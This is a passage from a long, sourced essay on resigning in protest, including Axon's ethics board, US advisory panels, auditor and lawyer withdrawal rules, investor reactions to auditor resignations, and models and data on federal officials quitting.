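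Accounts differ on whether Axon paused the project before or after the resignations. Al-Sibai's *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* describes the pause as a concession that had failed to satisfy the board, while The Markup places it after the resignations. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he already knew they were leaving. The project's announcement had also caused a public outcry, so the resignations were probably one of two main reasons for the pause.

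Smith played down what he was giving up, calling the school drone "an idea, not a product" in Axon's public statement about the pause, quoted by Government Fleet. By early 2023 Axon was promoting the concept again, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, and that July it bought a company that makes drones for military and police use. But in September 2023 Axon still had no Taser drone for sale.

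Axon also replaced its critics with a weaker advisory council. A company vice president leads it, and it considers a limited number of products each year. In 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The former board members published their own report in January 2023, calling for safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and human control over every use of force, but they could no longer see what Axon planned next.

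Axon has kept expanding in drones, and in November 2026 it became the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Another company has put a similar idea into schools. Remote pilots can now send drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel against an attacker at Deltona High School in Florida (Roebuck, 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*). Three states were due to have such drones in schools this academic year (CBS News, *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*). The board's resignation helped to delay Axon but could not stop other companies from developing similar drones.

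### When the institution wants the vacancies

A mass resignation is most likely to backfire when the officials in charge already want to replace the advisers. In May 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to renew the terms of several members of its Board of Scientific Counselors. Two others resigned in protest, which gave the agency two more seats to fill. In January 2018 nine of the twelve members of the National Park System Advisory Board resigned because the interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, had not met with them in his first year. His department said it welcomed their resignations. Most had only about four months left in their terms, so they gave up little by leaving.

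Six members of the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS resigned in June 2017, saying that President Trump did not care about the epidemic. That December, the White House dismissed all the members who had stayed, and the council did not meet again until March 2019.

The Fulbright Foreign Scholarship Board did more than advise, because Congress had given its members the final say over who receives the scholarships. In June 2025, eleven of the twelve members resigned, accusing the State Department of blocking people they had chosen (Treisman (2025), *Almost all of the Fulbright board resigns, citing Trump administration interference*). Their statement said they had left "rather than endorse" actions that they believed were unlawful. The department called their claims unfounded and their departure political (Case (2025), *Fulbright Board Quits, Says Trump Aides Blocked Scholarships*). President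 Biden had appointed them, and their resignations let the administration they were accusing choose their successors. They avoided taking part in actions they objected to, but they might have hindered the department more by continuing to vote and asking a court to enforce their decisions.

Two days before the Fulbright resignations, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the CDC. Thirteen of them had joined only the year before. His department said that if they stayed, the administration could not choose a majority of the committee until 2028, according to BioWorld. If all 17 had resigned in protest that spring, Kennedy could have chosen that majority without dismissing anyone.

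Kennedy soon named eight replacements, at least half of whom had expressed some scepticism about vaccines. One withdrew before the first meeting (The New York Times' *Vaccine Panel Gutted by Kennedy Loses a Member Ahead of First Meeting* (2025)). The new committee weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on Covid-19 shots.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the CDC's January cuts to the childhood vaccine list, set aside the committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had instead chosen "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). This part of the ruling depended on whom Kennedy had appointed,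 so the groups might have won it even if the old members had resigned. Robert Malone, one of the new advisers, quit the following week, complaining about hundreds of hours of "uncompensated labor" (Genetic Literacy Project, *RFK Jr.'s vaccine panel member quits in anger*).

The administration appealed only the order barring its appointees. It told the appeals court in October that the committee no longer had enough members to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. The empty seats hurt the government because it wanted recommendations that only a working committee could make. The British government was in the same position in 2010, until Parliament changed the law. The FDA and Axon could act without their advisers' consent, so vacancies hurt them much less.

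A partial walkout risks leaving the resigners' opponents in the majority. If only the eight people who opposed Axon's trial had resigned, the remaining four would all have supported it.

### Dismissals in 2026

The largest documented departures of American advisers in 2026 have been dismissals. On 24 April the White House fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Members serve staggered six-year terms meant to prevent complete turnover. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the government has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since Trump returned to office. Agencies can also keep a committee and rarely use it. FDA advisory committees had 63% fewer meeting days in 2025 than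 in 2024, according to a Public Citizen count reported in The Nation's Health. When an administration does not seek its advisers' endorsement, they have little to withdraw by resigning.

Some former advisers have kept advising outside the government. In July 2026 two nonprofits began reassembling former members of the EPA's clean air and children's health committees, according to *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026). Air-pollution experts whom the EPA had dismissed in 2018 reconvened in 2019 and recommended an annual limit on fine soot of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2024, under a different president, the EPA set the limit at 9. By then most of its official advisers had recommended the same range, so the unofficial panel may have had little effect on the limit.

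## How did auditors and lawyers turn resignation into a formal warning?

Advisers who resign usually have to publicize it themselves, but when an auditor of a public company in the United States or Britain resigns, the law requires the company, the auditor or both to tell outsiders. The rules for lawyers are weaker. An American lawyer may disown her earlier work when she leaves a client, which is called a noisy withdrawal, but a proposal to require this at public companies never took effect.

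An auditor here is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. Axon could carry on without its ethics board, but a publicly traded company must have an auditor. If the auditor resigns, the company has to find another while investors watch.

### What an American company must disclose

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gives a company four business days to report that its auditor has resigned, declined reappointment or been dismissed. The company does so on Form 8-K, which is for news that must be reported before the next quarterly report. Before the mid-1970s, companies had to report only the hiring of a new auditor. According to *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018), the SEC changed the rule because companies were sometimes slow to reveal serious disagreements.

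The company must also disclose any disagreements with the auditor during its two most recent fiscal years and the months since, according to SEC staff guidance. The same goes for "reportable events", which are serious problems the auditor raised, even if management did not dispute them. For example, the auditor may have said it could no longer trust what managers told it. Another example, from the law firm Perkins Coie, is new information that casts unresolved doubt on an earlier audit report.

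The company writes this account itself, so it has an obvious reason to describe a bitter parting as friendly. The rules therefore require the company to ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees, and to publish the reply. Under SEC guidance (2008), the company should also disclose if the auditor declines to write one. If the same rules had applied to Ruth, the engineer who resigned over the two-day valve test, her employer would have had to announce her departure, list her warnings and publish her answer to its version of events.

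### When the auditor suspects a crime

A separate procedure covers illegal acts. Congress added it in 1995 as Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, and the U.S. Code sets out the steps:

- The auditor tells management about a likely illegal act and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial.
- If the act materially affects the accounts, nobody fixes it, and the failure is serious enough to justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report, the auditor reports to the full board.
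- The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
- If no copy arrives, the auditor must either resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day.
- An auditor that resigns must send the report anyway, by the same deadline.

An auditor therefore cannot fulfil its duty just by resigning. If it deliberately fails to report, the SEC can fine it. But nobody can bring a private lawsuit against it over what it says in the report, a protection that few of the engineers and officials who resigned in protest had.

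The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2014) says the agency treats these reports as investigative records and keeps them confidential. An auditor that sends one must still write its public letter about the Form 8-K, according to the rule's text on FindLaw, so investors learn that the auditor has left and perhaps why.

Auditors seem to use the procedure rarely. The SEC estimated in 2014 that the procedure added ten hours of reporting work a year in total across all companies, a rough figure for paperwork purposes. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the SEC had closed 11 of the reports without formal action. SEC officials said they investigated every report and some companies had corrected the problems after talking to them. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report likely illegal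 acts, so some had evidently stayed silent despite the law.

### Britain's statement of reasons

Britain relies more on the auditor's own explanation. Under section 519 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must supply a statement of its reasons whenever it leaves, and failing to do so is a crime. Its resignation has no effect until it supplies the statement. Auditors of other companies can leave without explanation in some routine circumstances, such as when the company is being wound up.

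The auditor sends a copy of the statement to the audit regulator at the same time. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can block it only if the auditor is using the procedure "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". Unless the company goes to court, the auditor must also file the statement on the public register within about four weeks. Under section 518 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a listed company's auditor that resigns can also make the directors call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation, and none of the officials or engineers who resigned in protest had a comparable right.

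Auditors seldom use these powers to say much. An independent review by Donald Brydon found that the vast majority of resignation statements had little substance, according to *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022) from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. Brydon wanted auditors to answer specific questions, including whether the company had withheld information and whether they still trusted management. The government agreed in 2021 that the existing law was failing to inform shareholders, but the Act as it stood in November 2024 did not include his questions.

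The government thought auditors might fear lawsuits. ICAEW said auditors it had spoken to denied this, but warned that they might want legal advice before answering Brydon's questions, which would delay the statements. Whatever the cause, a legal duty to explain a resignation has not been enough to produce a useful explanation.

### OPM Leasing and the silent lawyers

Lawyers face a harder conflict because clients confide in them expecting secrecy. The OPM Leasing Services case shows what can happen when lawyers resign without revealing what the client told them.

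OPM was a privately owned New York company that borrowed money to buy computers and leased them to large businesses. Its owners forged leases and used them as security for loans, eventually defrauding lenders of more than $200 million. The law firm Singer Hutner, which handled the loans, depended on OPM for more than half its income.

In June 1980 Myron Goodman, one of OPM's owners, told the firm that he had done something seriously wrong but would not give details. The firm consulted legal ethics experts, who said it could keep working for OPM and had to keep the confession secret. Over the summer it closed tens of millions of dollars in further loans, relying on Goodman's written assurances that they were genuine, though many were not. In September he admitted more of the fraud, and the firm decided to resign.

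Singer Hutner withdrew gradually and told outsiders that it and OPM had agreed to part. OPM turned to another law firm, Kaye Scholer. A partner there phoned an acquaintance at Singer Hutner to ask about the change but learned nothing about the fraud. Kaye Scholer took the work and unwittingly helped OPM obtain more fraudulent loans. OPM collapsed in early 1981, and both owners went to prison.

Singer Hutner resigned quietly and achieved only one of the five outcomes, ending its own participation. Its resignation may even have helped the fraud a little, because a well-known replacement could reassure lenders who might otherwise have wondered about the change. A lawyer is easier to replace when her successor does not know why she left.

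### The compromise of 1983

OPM was in the news while the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of lawyers, was rewriting its model rules of conduct. State courts set the binding rules, usually by adapting the ABA's. In February 1983 the ABA's House of Delegates approved a strict version of Rule 1.6, on confidentiality. It allowed a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent a crime likely to cause imminent death or serious injury, or to defend herself in a dispute, but not to stop a financial fraud.

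Many lawyers disliked this result. Six months later the delegates kept the rule but added a comment allowing a lawyer to give notice of her withdrawal and to "withdraw or disaffirm any opinion, document, affirmation, or the like". Pope, in *Rule 1.6 and the noisy withdrawal*, calls this a loophole produced by political compromise. The lawyer could not tell a bank that her client was a fraud, but she could write to the bank disowning her opinion on the client's loan, and any competent banker would understand what that meant. If Singer Hutner had sent OPM's lenders such a letter, they would probably have stopped lending until they had checked the leases.

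The compromise left it unclear when a lawyer could send such a letter. The ABA's ethics committee proposed in 1991 to let lawyers openly report frauds that had used their services, but the delegates rejected this by a wide margin. The committee tried again the next year in Formal Opinion 92-366, this time by interpreting the existing rules.

Suppose a lawyer has assured a bank that her client's sales contracts are valid, and then discovers that the client forged them. The opinion requires her to stop any work that would help the fraud continue. If the client is still using her letter to borrow money, she may disown it, even though the bank will guess why. But if the fraud is over and she has no reason to expect another, she may resign but may not disown the letter. This distinction protects future victims, but it doesn't inform the bank that has already lent the money. It also gives a dishonest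 client a reason to insist, as Goodman had, that the fraud has ended.

According to Pope, most states that adopted the ABA's rules had already rejected its strict version of Rule 1.6 and allowed lawyers to reveal a fraud to prevent it, repair the damage, or both. A lawyer's freedom to warn others therefore depended heavily on where she practised.

### What the SEC proposed after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debt and inflate profits. Lawyers at its main outside firm, Vinson & Elkins, had doubts about some of these deals and told Enron's in-house lawyers, but not its board. Morrison (2003), in *Turn Up the Volume*, notes that Enron was the firm's largest client and paid it about $35.6 million in 2001, or 7.8% of the firm's revenue. The firm's former managing partner said Enron's protocol was for outside lawyers to take their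 concerns to its in-house counsel.

Congress responded in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 by telling the SEC to make lawyers report evidence of violations up the ladder within a company. In November the SEC proposed that an outside lawyer would also have to resign if the board did not respond properly to evidence of a serious violation that was continuing or about to happen, and that was likely to substantially harm the company or its investors. She would have to tell the SEC by the next business day that she had left for "professional considerations", and then disown any filings she had worked on that might be materially false.

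Simon (2003) explains in *Proposed SEC Standards* that an in-house lawyer would have to disown the filings but could keep her job, because quitting seemed too heavy a burden. The company's chief legal officer would also have to tell any replacement lawyer why the previous one had left. That requirement would have dealt with the silence that misled Kaye Scholer.

Most people who commented on noisy withdrawal opposed it. The American Bar Association (2002) argued that notifying the SEC would amount to revealing a confidence, since it would promptly trigger an investigation and perhaps lawsuits. Companies would then stop consulting lawyers about close questions, and lawyers would lose the chance to talk them out of breaking the law. A lawyer might also be wrong about a violation and alarm the market, when more time with managers might have shown her the mistake. If she revealed a confidence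 by mistake, her client might sue her under state law.

Supporters replied that up-the-ladder reporting is of little use if the people at the top can ignore the report, according to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). Morrison argues that compulsory withdrawal with notice fits lawyers' existing ethical principles. The ABA supported part of his argument in its letter, where it acknowledged that lawyers must already withdraw from helping a fraud and may sometimes have to disown documents. The dispute was therefore partly about who should decide when a situation was serious enough to require these steps.

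The ABA's strongest argument was that compulsory warnings could make managers less candid with their lawyers. A public company must have an auditor, but its managers can leave a lawyer out of a meeting. Compulsory warnings could therefore do more harm by reducing advice from lawyers than by reducing information from auditors. Nobody had good evidence of how large that harm would be, and a company that excluded its lawyers would also have found it harder to prepare its filings. OPM and Enron, though, were clear examples of the harm that silence could do.

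In January 2003 the SEC proposed an alternative much closer to the rules for auditors. The lawyer would still have to resign, but she would notify only her client. The company would then have two business days to report her withdrawal publicly, usually on Form 8-K, and she could tell the SEC if the company did not. This would have spared lawyers what Simon calls the "painful and unprofitable experience" of informing on their own clients. It would have been harder on companies in one respect, because investors would have learned of the withdrawal along with the SEC.

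### What became law

The SEC adopted only the up-the-ladder reporting rule and a rule permitting lawyers to disclose. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer. If she does not get an appropriate response, she must go to the board or one of its committees. After that, she may reveal confidential information to the SEC to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm, to stop the company from lying to the agency in an investigation, or to repair harm her work helped cause.

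This permission is stronger than a noisy withdrawal in that the lawyer can tell the SEC what happened and doesn't have to resign first. But because disclosure is optional, a lawyer whose firm depends on the client has a strong incentive not to disclose. Under a compulsory rule, she could have told angry partners and clients that she had no choice.

The SEC had adopted neither version of compulsory withdrawal by 2026, more than 23 years after it last asked for comments. The ABA went further in August 2003 than it had in 1983. Its delegates narrowly voted to let lawyers reveal confidences to prevent or repair substantial financial harm from a crime or fraud in which the client had used their services. In a state with that rule, Singer Hutner would have been allowed, but not required, to tell OPM's lenders the truth.

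### Do investors take the warning seriously?

Auditors resign often enough for researchers to measure how outsiders respond. Researchers usually compare the change in a company's share price with the change that the wider market's movements would predict. The difference is called an abnormal return.

Donald Wells and Martha Loudder studied auditor resignations between 1988 and 1991. A survey of earlier research in *The Impact of the Auditor's Change* puts their sample at 86 companies. Their summary in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing* (1997) reports that share prices fell when the Form 8-K reporting the resignation came out. Most of the companies had not disclosed the auditor's reason, so Wells and Loudder suggested that investors took the resignation itself as a sign that the auditor knew something bad.

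Later research gives more weight to the reasons for an auditor's departure. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) examined 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, 118 of which involved reportable events. Shares in those 118 companies had an average abnormal return of −2.75% over three days and −5.53% over seven. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for whether the auditor had resigned. Investors also reacted more strongly to doubts about whether the accounts or management were reliable than to weak internal controls.

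Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005), in *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?*, studied 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. In about a quarter, the company disclosed a dispute over its accounting or over whether its controls were adequate, and its share price fell. In the rest, they found no effect on the share price. They concluded that investors learn nothing from a resignation by itself, which is hard to reconcile with Wells and Loudder's result. One possible reason is that auditors had begun to drop risky clients routinely, so investors could infer less from an unexplained departure.

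Outsiders also can't be sure who ended the relationship. A company that expects its auditor to quit can dismiss it first and report a dismissal. An auditor can also resign amicably with long notice, and on the form this looks worse than a hurried dismissal. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* therefore also looks at whether the company had a new auditor ready.

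A 2008 study by Lynch found that when a company announced a departure without naming a successor, its shares had an average abnormal return of −2.86% if it reported a resignation and −1.06% if it reported a dismissal. When the company named the successor at the same time, Lynch found no significant effect. The 2018 study found that companies that reported a resignation and named no successor were the most likely to show signs of manipulated accounts and approaching bankruptcy.

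A resignation can also make it harder for a company to find a new auditor. *Auditor resignations and the market for audit services* compared 156 resignations with 375 dismissals and found that the six largest accounting firms were less likely to take over after a resignation than after a dismissal, even when the companies carried similar legal risks. The law firm Kaye Scholer had no comparable warning about OPM when it took over as the company's counsel in 1980.

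Share prices may also reflect trouble that investors already knew about. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (Choi, Mande and Son, 2019) found that prices began falling 60 days before the announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards. Some investors may have heard about the dispute early, or auditors may tend to leave companies that are already doing badly. Researchers who look only at the days around the announcement could therefore miss much of the reaction, while those who look at the whole three months could blame the resignation for a decline that was happening anyway.

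An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher controls what people know. Schneider (2015), in *Does information about auditor switches affect investing decisions?*, gave groups of participants different versions of a company's story and asked them to divide $10,000 between the company and a money market account. Those who read about a change of auditor thought the company riskier, but invested only marginally less. Whether the auditor had resigned or been dismissed made no significant difference, and mentioning a disagreement had no effect either. People dividing hypothetical money may be less attentive than professional investors, but the result gives reason to doubt that ordinary shareholders understand the finer points of these disclosures.

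Overall, the studies show a modest response of a few per cent, most reliable when the company discloses a specific problem. Britain's vague statements are therefore a bigger defect than they may seem, because they leave out the details that investors use.

### How many alarms are false?

An auditor's resignation can be a good warning of misreporting and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of companies misreport their accounts, and that auditors resign from 20% of those companies and 2% of the honest ones. Auditors are then ten times as likely to leave a dishonest client, but about five in six resignations are still from honest companies, because there are so many more of them.

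Among 10,000 companies, 200 misreport, and 40 of those lose their auditors. The other 9,800 are honest, and 196 of them lose theirs. About 17% of the resignations (40 of 236) are at companies that misreport, so a resignation raises the probability of misreporting from 2% to 17%. That is a good reason to investigate, but about five in six of the companies whose auditors resign are honest. The auditors of the other 160 companies that misreport stay, so the absence of a resignation gives an investor little reassurance.

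A resignation can be stronger evidence of misreporting when the auditor gives a reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that auditors name a specific problem in half of the 40 resignations from dishonest companies and in a tenth of the 196 from honest ones. About 40 resignations then come with a reason, and roughly half of those are from companies that are misreporting. Only about 10% of the unexplained resignations are from such companies. The same arithmetic would apply to outside auditors for AI companies, if their resignations ever became a recognised warning.

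Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four largest accounting firms, turned its resignation as auditor of Super Micro Computer into a warning by stating its reasons. Super Micro makes servers, many of them for AI. EY had become its auditor in 2023 and had not yet completed a full year's audit. In July 2024 EY raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls, and the board appointed a special committee to investigate. EY resigned on 24 October 2024, before the committee had finished, writing that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management".

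Super Micro filed its Form 8-K on 30 October, the last day allowed, and said that it disagreed with EY's decision. Its shares fell by about a third that day, roughly ten times the average falls in the studies. Investors had other reasons to worry. In August, a short seller, which profits when a share price falls, had accused the company of accounting manipulation, and Super Micro had then delayed its annual report. In 2020 it had paid $17.5 million to settle SEC charges over earlier accounting violations. Given this history, the starting probability was well above 2%. A starting probability of 10% would rise to about 53% using the resignation rates in the first example.

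On 2 December the company announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and that the facts it had examined did not support EY's conclusions. The shares rose by more than a quarter. The committee's finding about the board should be treated with some caution, because the board had set up the committee. Better evidence came in February 2025, when a new auditor, BDO, approved the accounts for the year that EY had been auditing. Super Micro did not have to restate its earlier results.

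EY's resignation therefore looks like a false alarm on the question that mattered most to shareholders, whether the published figures were wrong. However, EY had said that it could not rely on the people who produced the figures, not that the figures were wrong, and its earlier concerns had included internal controls. The special committee itself recommended replacing the chief financial officer, and the annual report that BDO approved disclosed material weaknesses in the company's controls over financial reporting.

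## How do institutions absorb resignations?

Four months after EY resigned, Super Micro had a new auditor and an approved set of accounts. Most of the institutions in the earlier cases also carried on after people left or objected. Their leaders relied on a few responses, often several at once:

- Replace the person. The Justice Department found another lawyer to sign the motion in the Adams case.
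- Make silence a condition of leaving, as security officers at Los Alamos did with Rotblat.
- Treat the departure as a personal matter. The Foreign Office offered Carne Ross psychiatric counselling when he left over Iraq.
- Attack the person's credibility. General Electric said its three engineers had never raised any broad concern with management.
- Agree and carry on. The Pentagon official who answered David Parnas accepted that existing programming methods would probably be unreliable, but the missile-defence programme continued.
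- Reform. The British government gave scientific advisers a written right to disagree in public after members of its drugs council walked out.

Institutions keep the work going by replacing the person who resigned. They limit what outsiders learn or believe by silencing the person, attributing the resignation to personal reasons or attacking the person's credibility. Leaders need to do this only when someone outside might act. Reform demands the most of leaders, and it usually took outside pressure as well as a protest. Thiokol, for example, restored Allan McDonald's position only after a congressman threatened its NASA contracts.

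### A model of quitting

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, modelled an institution that can always replace the people who leave. The model has two players, a president and a career official, and two periods separated by an election. Each policy is a point on a line, with the existing policy at zero. One possible president wants to move policy to the left of zero, and the other to the right.

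Officials come in two types. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about their pay. The official in the first period is a zealot who wants policy to move right. (The results are the same in mirror image for one who wants it to move left.)

In each period, the president and the official both try to turn what they want into a workable plan. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. The burden of effort equals its square, so doubling the chance of success quadruples the burden. The president then picks one of the plans or keeps the existing policy, and the official decides whether to help carry out his choice or quit. If she quits, a slacker replaces her and the policy goes ahead unchanged.

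She may still want to quit to avoid taking part in a bad policy. In the model, such a policy hurts her only if she takes part in it. If she wants policy *b* and the president chooses *x*, taking part is worth |*b*| − |*b* − *x*| to her, which is how much closer the new policy is to what she wants than the old one was. She quits when this value is negative and the loss is bigger than what she expects to gain from still being in her post after the election.

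### Why moderates leave and strong opponents wait

Suppose the official wants policy at 30, and a hostile president moves it from 0 to −10. Policy is now 40 steps from her goal instead of 30, so she loses 10 by taking part. If a friendlier president wins the election and adopts her plan, she gains 30. If another hostile president wins, she can quit then and lose nothing more. Ignoring the effort involved and the risk that her planning fails, staying is worth 30*p* − 10, where *p* is the probability of a friendlier successor. She should stay only if *p* is above one in three. At even odds, staying is worth 5, but at one in four it is worth −2.5, so she quits.

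In this example she also has two colleagues, a moderate who wants policy at 12 and a strong opponent of the president who wants it at 60. Each also loses 10 by taking part, because the president has moved policy ten steps further from what they want. The moderate could gain only 12 from a friendlier successor, so he needs the probability of one to be above five in six to stay. The strong opponent could gain 60, so the probability only has to be above one in six. If the election is a coin toss, the moderate quits and the strong opponent stays, a strategy Cameron and de Figueiredo call "wait them out".

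Moderates can also quit under a president from their own side. If he moves policy from 0 to 30, an official who wanted it at 5 ends up 25 steps from her goal instead of 5, and in the model almost everyone in her position leaves. An official who wanted it at 14 ends up 16 steps away instead of 14. She might stay in the hope that the president's next plan fails and he accepts a milder one from her.

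Alternating presidents from opposite extremes drive out the moderates who care about policy, and slackers replace them. In the starkest case, an agency ends up with only extremists and slackers, and policy swings sharply from one administration to the next.

A president who drives out officials who oppose his policies loses little. He gets the policy he wanted, and those officials weren't helping him anyway, since they don't bother to draft plans he would reject. The next president from the other party suffers instead, because many officials who would have worked hard for him have left. Higher pay could persuade them to stay, but each president would then be paying his opponents extra for a rival's benefit.

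### What personnel records show

Some officials leave when a hostile president arrives, but the effect is small and mostly limited to the top. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) studied the records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011. They focused on career members of the Senior Executive Service, about 7,000 managers who work just below the president's appointees. About 7.7% of these managers left in an ordinary year. The rate rose by 1.6 percentage points in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures.

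The effect was larger where the agency's mission clashed with the president's politics, as when a Republican takes over an agency that experts rate as liberal. Over three years, an estimated 25.9% of senior executives left if a new president took office, their agency clashed with him and he gave its work low priority. Without those conditions, 19.8% left, so political conflict accounted for about six departures per hundred executives.

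Staff in the grades just below the executives were slightly less likely to leave in a new president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suggest that they stayed to compete for the jobs opening up above them. This helps explain why people who resign in protest are so easy to replace. Their departure offers someone else a promotion, and that person need not be a slacker.

Bolton and colleagues measured the politics of agencies rather than individuals. In *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker used a 2014 survey in which senior executives described their own politics. They followed 821 of these executives from March 2015 to July 2017. Before Donald Trump's first election, ideology made no measurable difference to who left. In the first six months of his administration, an estimated 15% of liberals and 6% of conservatives left.

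This fits the model's prediction that opponents leave, but not that the strongest opponents stay, because departures rose as executives' views got further from the president's. The test isn't decisive. Doherty and colleagues fitted a single trend from liberal to conservative, which would miss a small group of very liberal executives who waited, and fewer than 6% of respondents called themselves very liberal. Some liberals also left between the election and the inauguration, before Trump could impose any policy, whereas officials in the model quit only after they have seen the policy.

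The idea that agencies gradually lose their moderates has less support. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. In the career civil service, the share of Democrats hardly moved, and there was no sign of opponents leaving in large numbers whenever the presidency changed parties. Party registration cannot distinguish a moderate Democrat from a radical one, however, so some loss of moderates could have gone unseen.

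### The departures of 2025

Pew Research Center (2026) counted 348,219 people who left federal employment in 2025, 80.8% more than in 2024. The senior ranks shrank especially fast. According to Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, the number of career senior executives fell 28%, from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. The number fell partly because the Trump administration left some posts empty. Over the same year, the number of political appointees in the main category that needs no Senate approval reached 1,835, the highest in at least 40 years.

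Not all these departures can be counted as protests. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* reports that more than 150,000 employees accepted an offer of up to nearly eight months' paid leave in return for resigning. Some of them may have hated the administration, but others may have been about to retire. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025), the government's personnel office estimated in December that 317,000 people would leave that year, including 129,000 through routine turnover and about 24,000 involuntarily.

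Survey data offer a better test of whether opponents left faster. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) compared federal workers with state and local government employees in a large Gallup panel. Federal workers' job satisfaction fell by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second quarter of 2025, enough to move a worker from the median to about the 34th percentile. Democrats and independents accounted for nearly all of the decline. The share of federal workers looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points early in the year, then fell back.

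If the model is right, Democrats should have left faster than Republicans, but Fenizia and Makridis found no partisan difference in departures. This part of their analysis leaves out people who stopped working or took jobs outside government, a serious gap in a test of who quits. Their result is therefore better evidence that many unhappy people stayed than that opponents and supporters left at the same rate.

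### What the model leaves out

Cameron and de Figueiredo's "Quitting in Protest" models an official who, despite the title, leaves quietly, so nobody outside government can respond. The model cannot show that protest resignations are futile, because it assumes from the start that the policy goes ahead. Nixon found someone to fire the Watergate prosecutor, as the model would suggest, but the public reaction then made him back down.

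Threats to resign have no force in the model either, since the president loses nothing in the current term when an official leaves. Real presidents sometimes give way to such threats, as George W. Bush did over secret surveillance in 2004. A real replacement may also lack the skill to do the job. Cameron and de Figueiredo acknowledge that experience could make long-serving officials better at designing policy, in which case losing them would do more harm than the model allows. But an agency could repair some of the damage by recruiting new people who care about policy.

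An official can wait for the next election only if the president cannot dismiss her first, and in the model he has no power to do so. The Trump administration has created a job category, Schedule Policy/Career, which the Partnership for Public Service expects will remove civil service protections from tens of thousands of employees who influence policy. Strong opponents in those jobs may not be able to wait that long.

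How willing strong opponents are to stay also depends on how one measures their loss. Cameron and de Figueiredo measure it by the distance between the policy and the one the official wants, so a move in the wrong direction hurts a moderate and a strong opponent equally. Bolton and colleagues assume that the harm grows with the square of that distance. If a president moves policy one step the wrong way, the harm rises by 3 (from 1 to 4) for an official who wanted one step the other way, and by 7 (from 9 to 16) for one who wanted three. Strong opponents still have the most to gain later, but staying now hurts them most. This assumption fits the departures of 2017 better.

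The basic model also leaves out pay and pensions. Doherty and colleagues found that executives who were eligible to retire were about twice as likely to leave in any given month as those who were not. For many officials, the financial cost of resigning on principle depends heavily on their age.

### What happens to dissenters and to those who stay

Leaders sometimes push their opponents to leave instead of waiting for them to resign. Doherty and colleagues report that Fred Malek, an aide to President Nixon, circulated a manual on how to make civil servants leave. It recommended asking them bluntly to go, or giving them work that required constant travel or a move to another city. Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, listed employees whose views conflicted with the administration's and marked them for reassignment, demotion or removal. In President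 Trump's first term, the Interior Department moved a scientist who worked on climate change to an accounting office. Its secretary, Ryan Zinke, told Congress that he used reassignments to encourage people to leave.

These examples do not show how common such pressure is, but the departures of 2017 offer some indirect evidence. Over six months, 15% of the executives with the widest responsibilities left, compared with 5% of those with the narrowest. One would expect this gap if the new administration was targeting people who could obstruct it, though some executives may have left before anyone pressed them.

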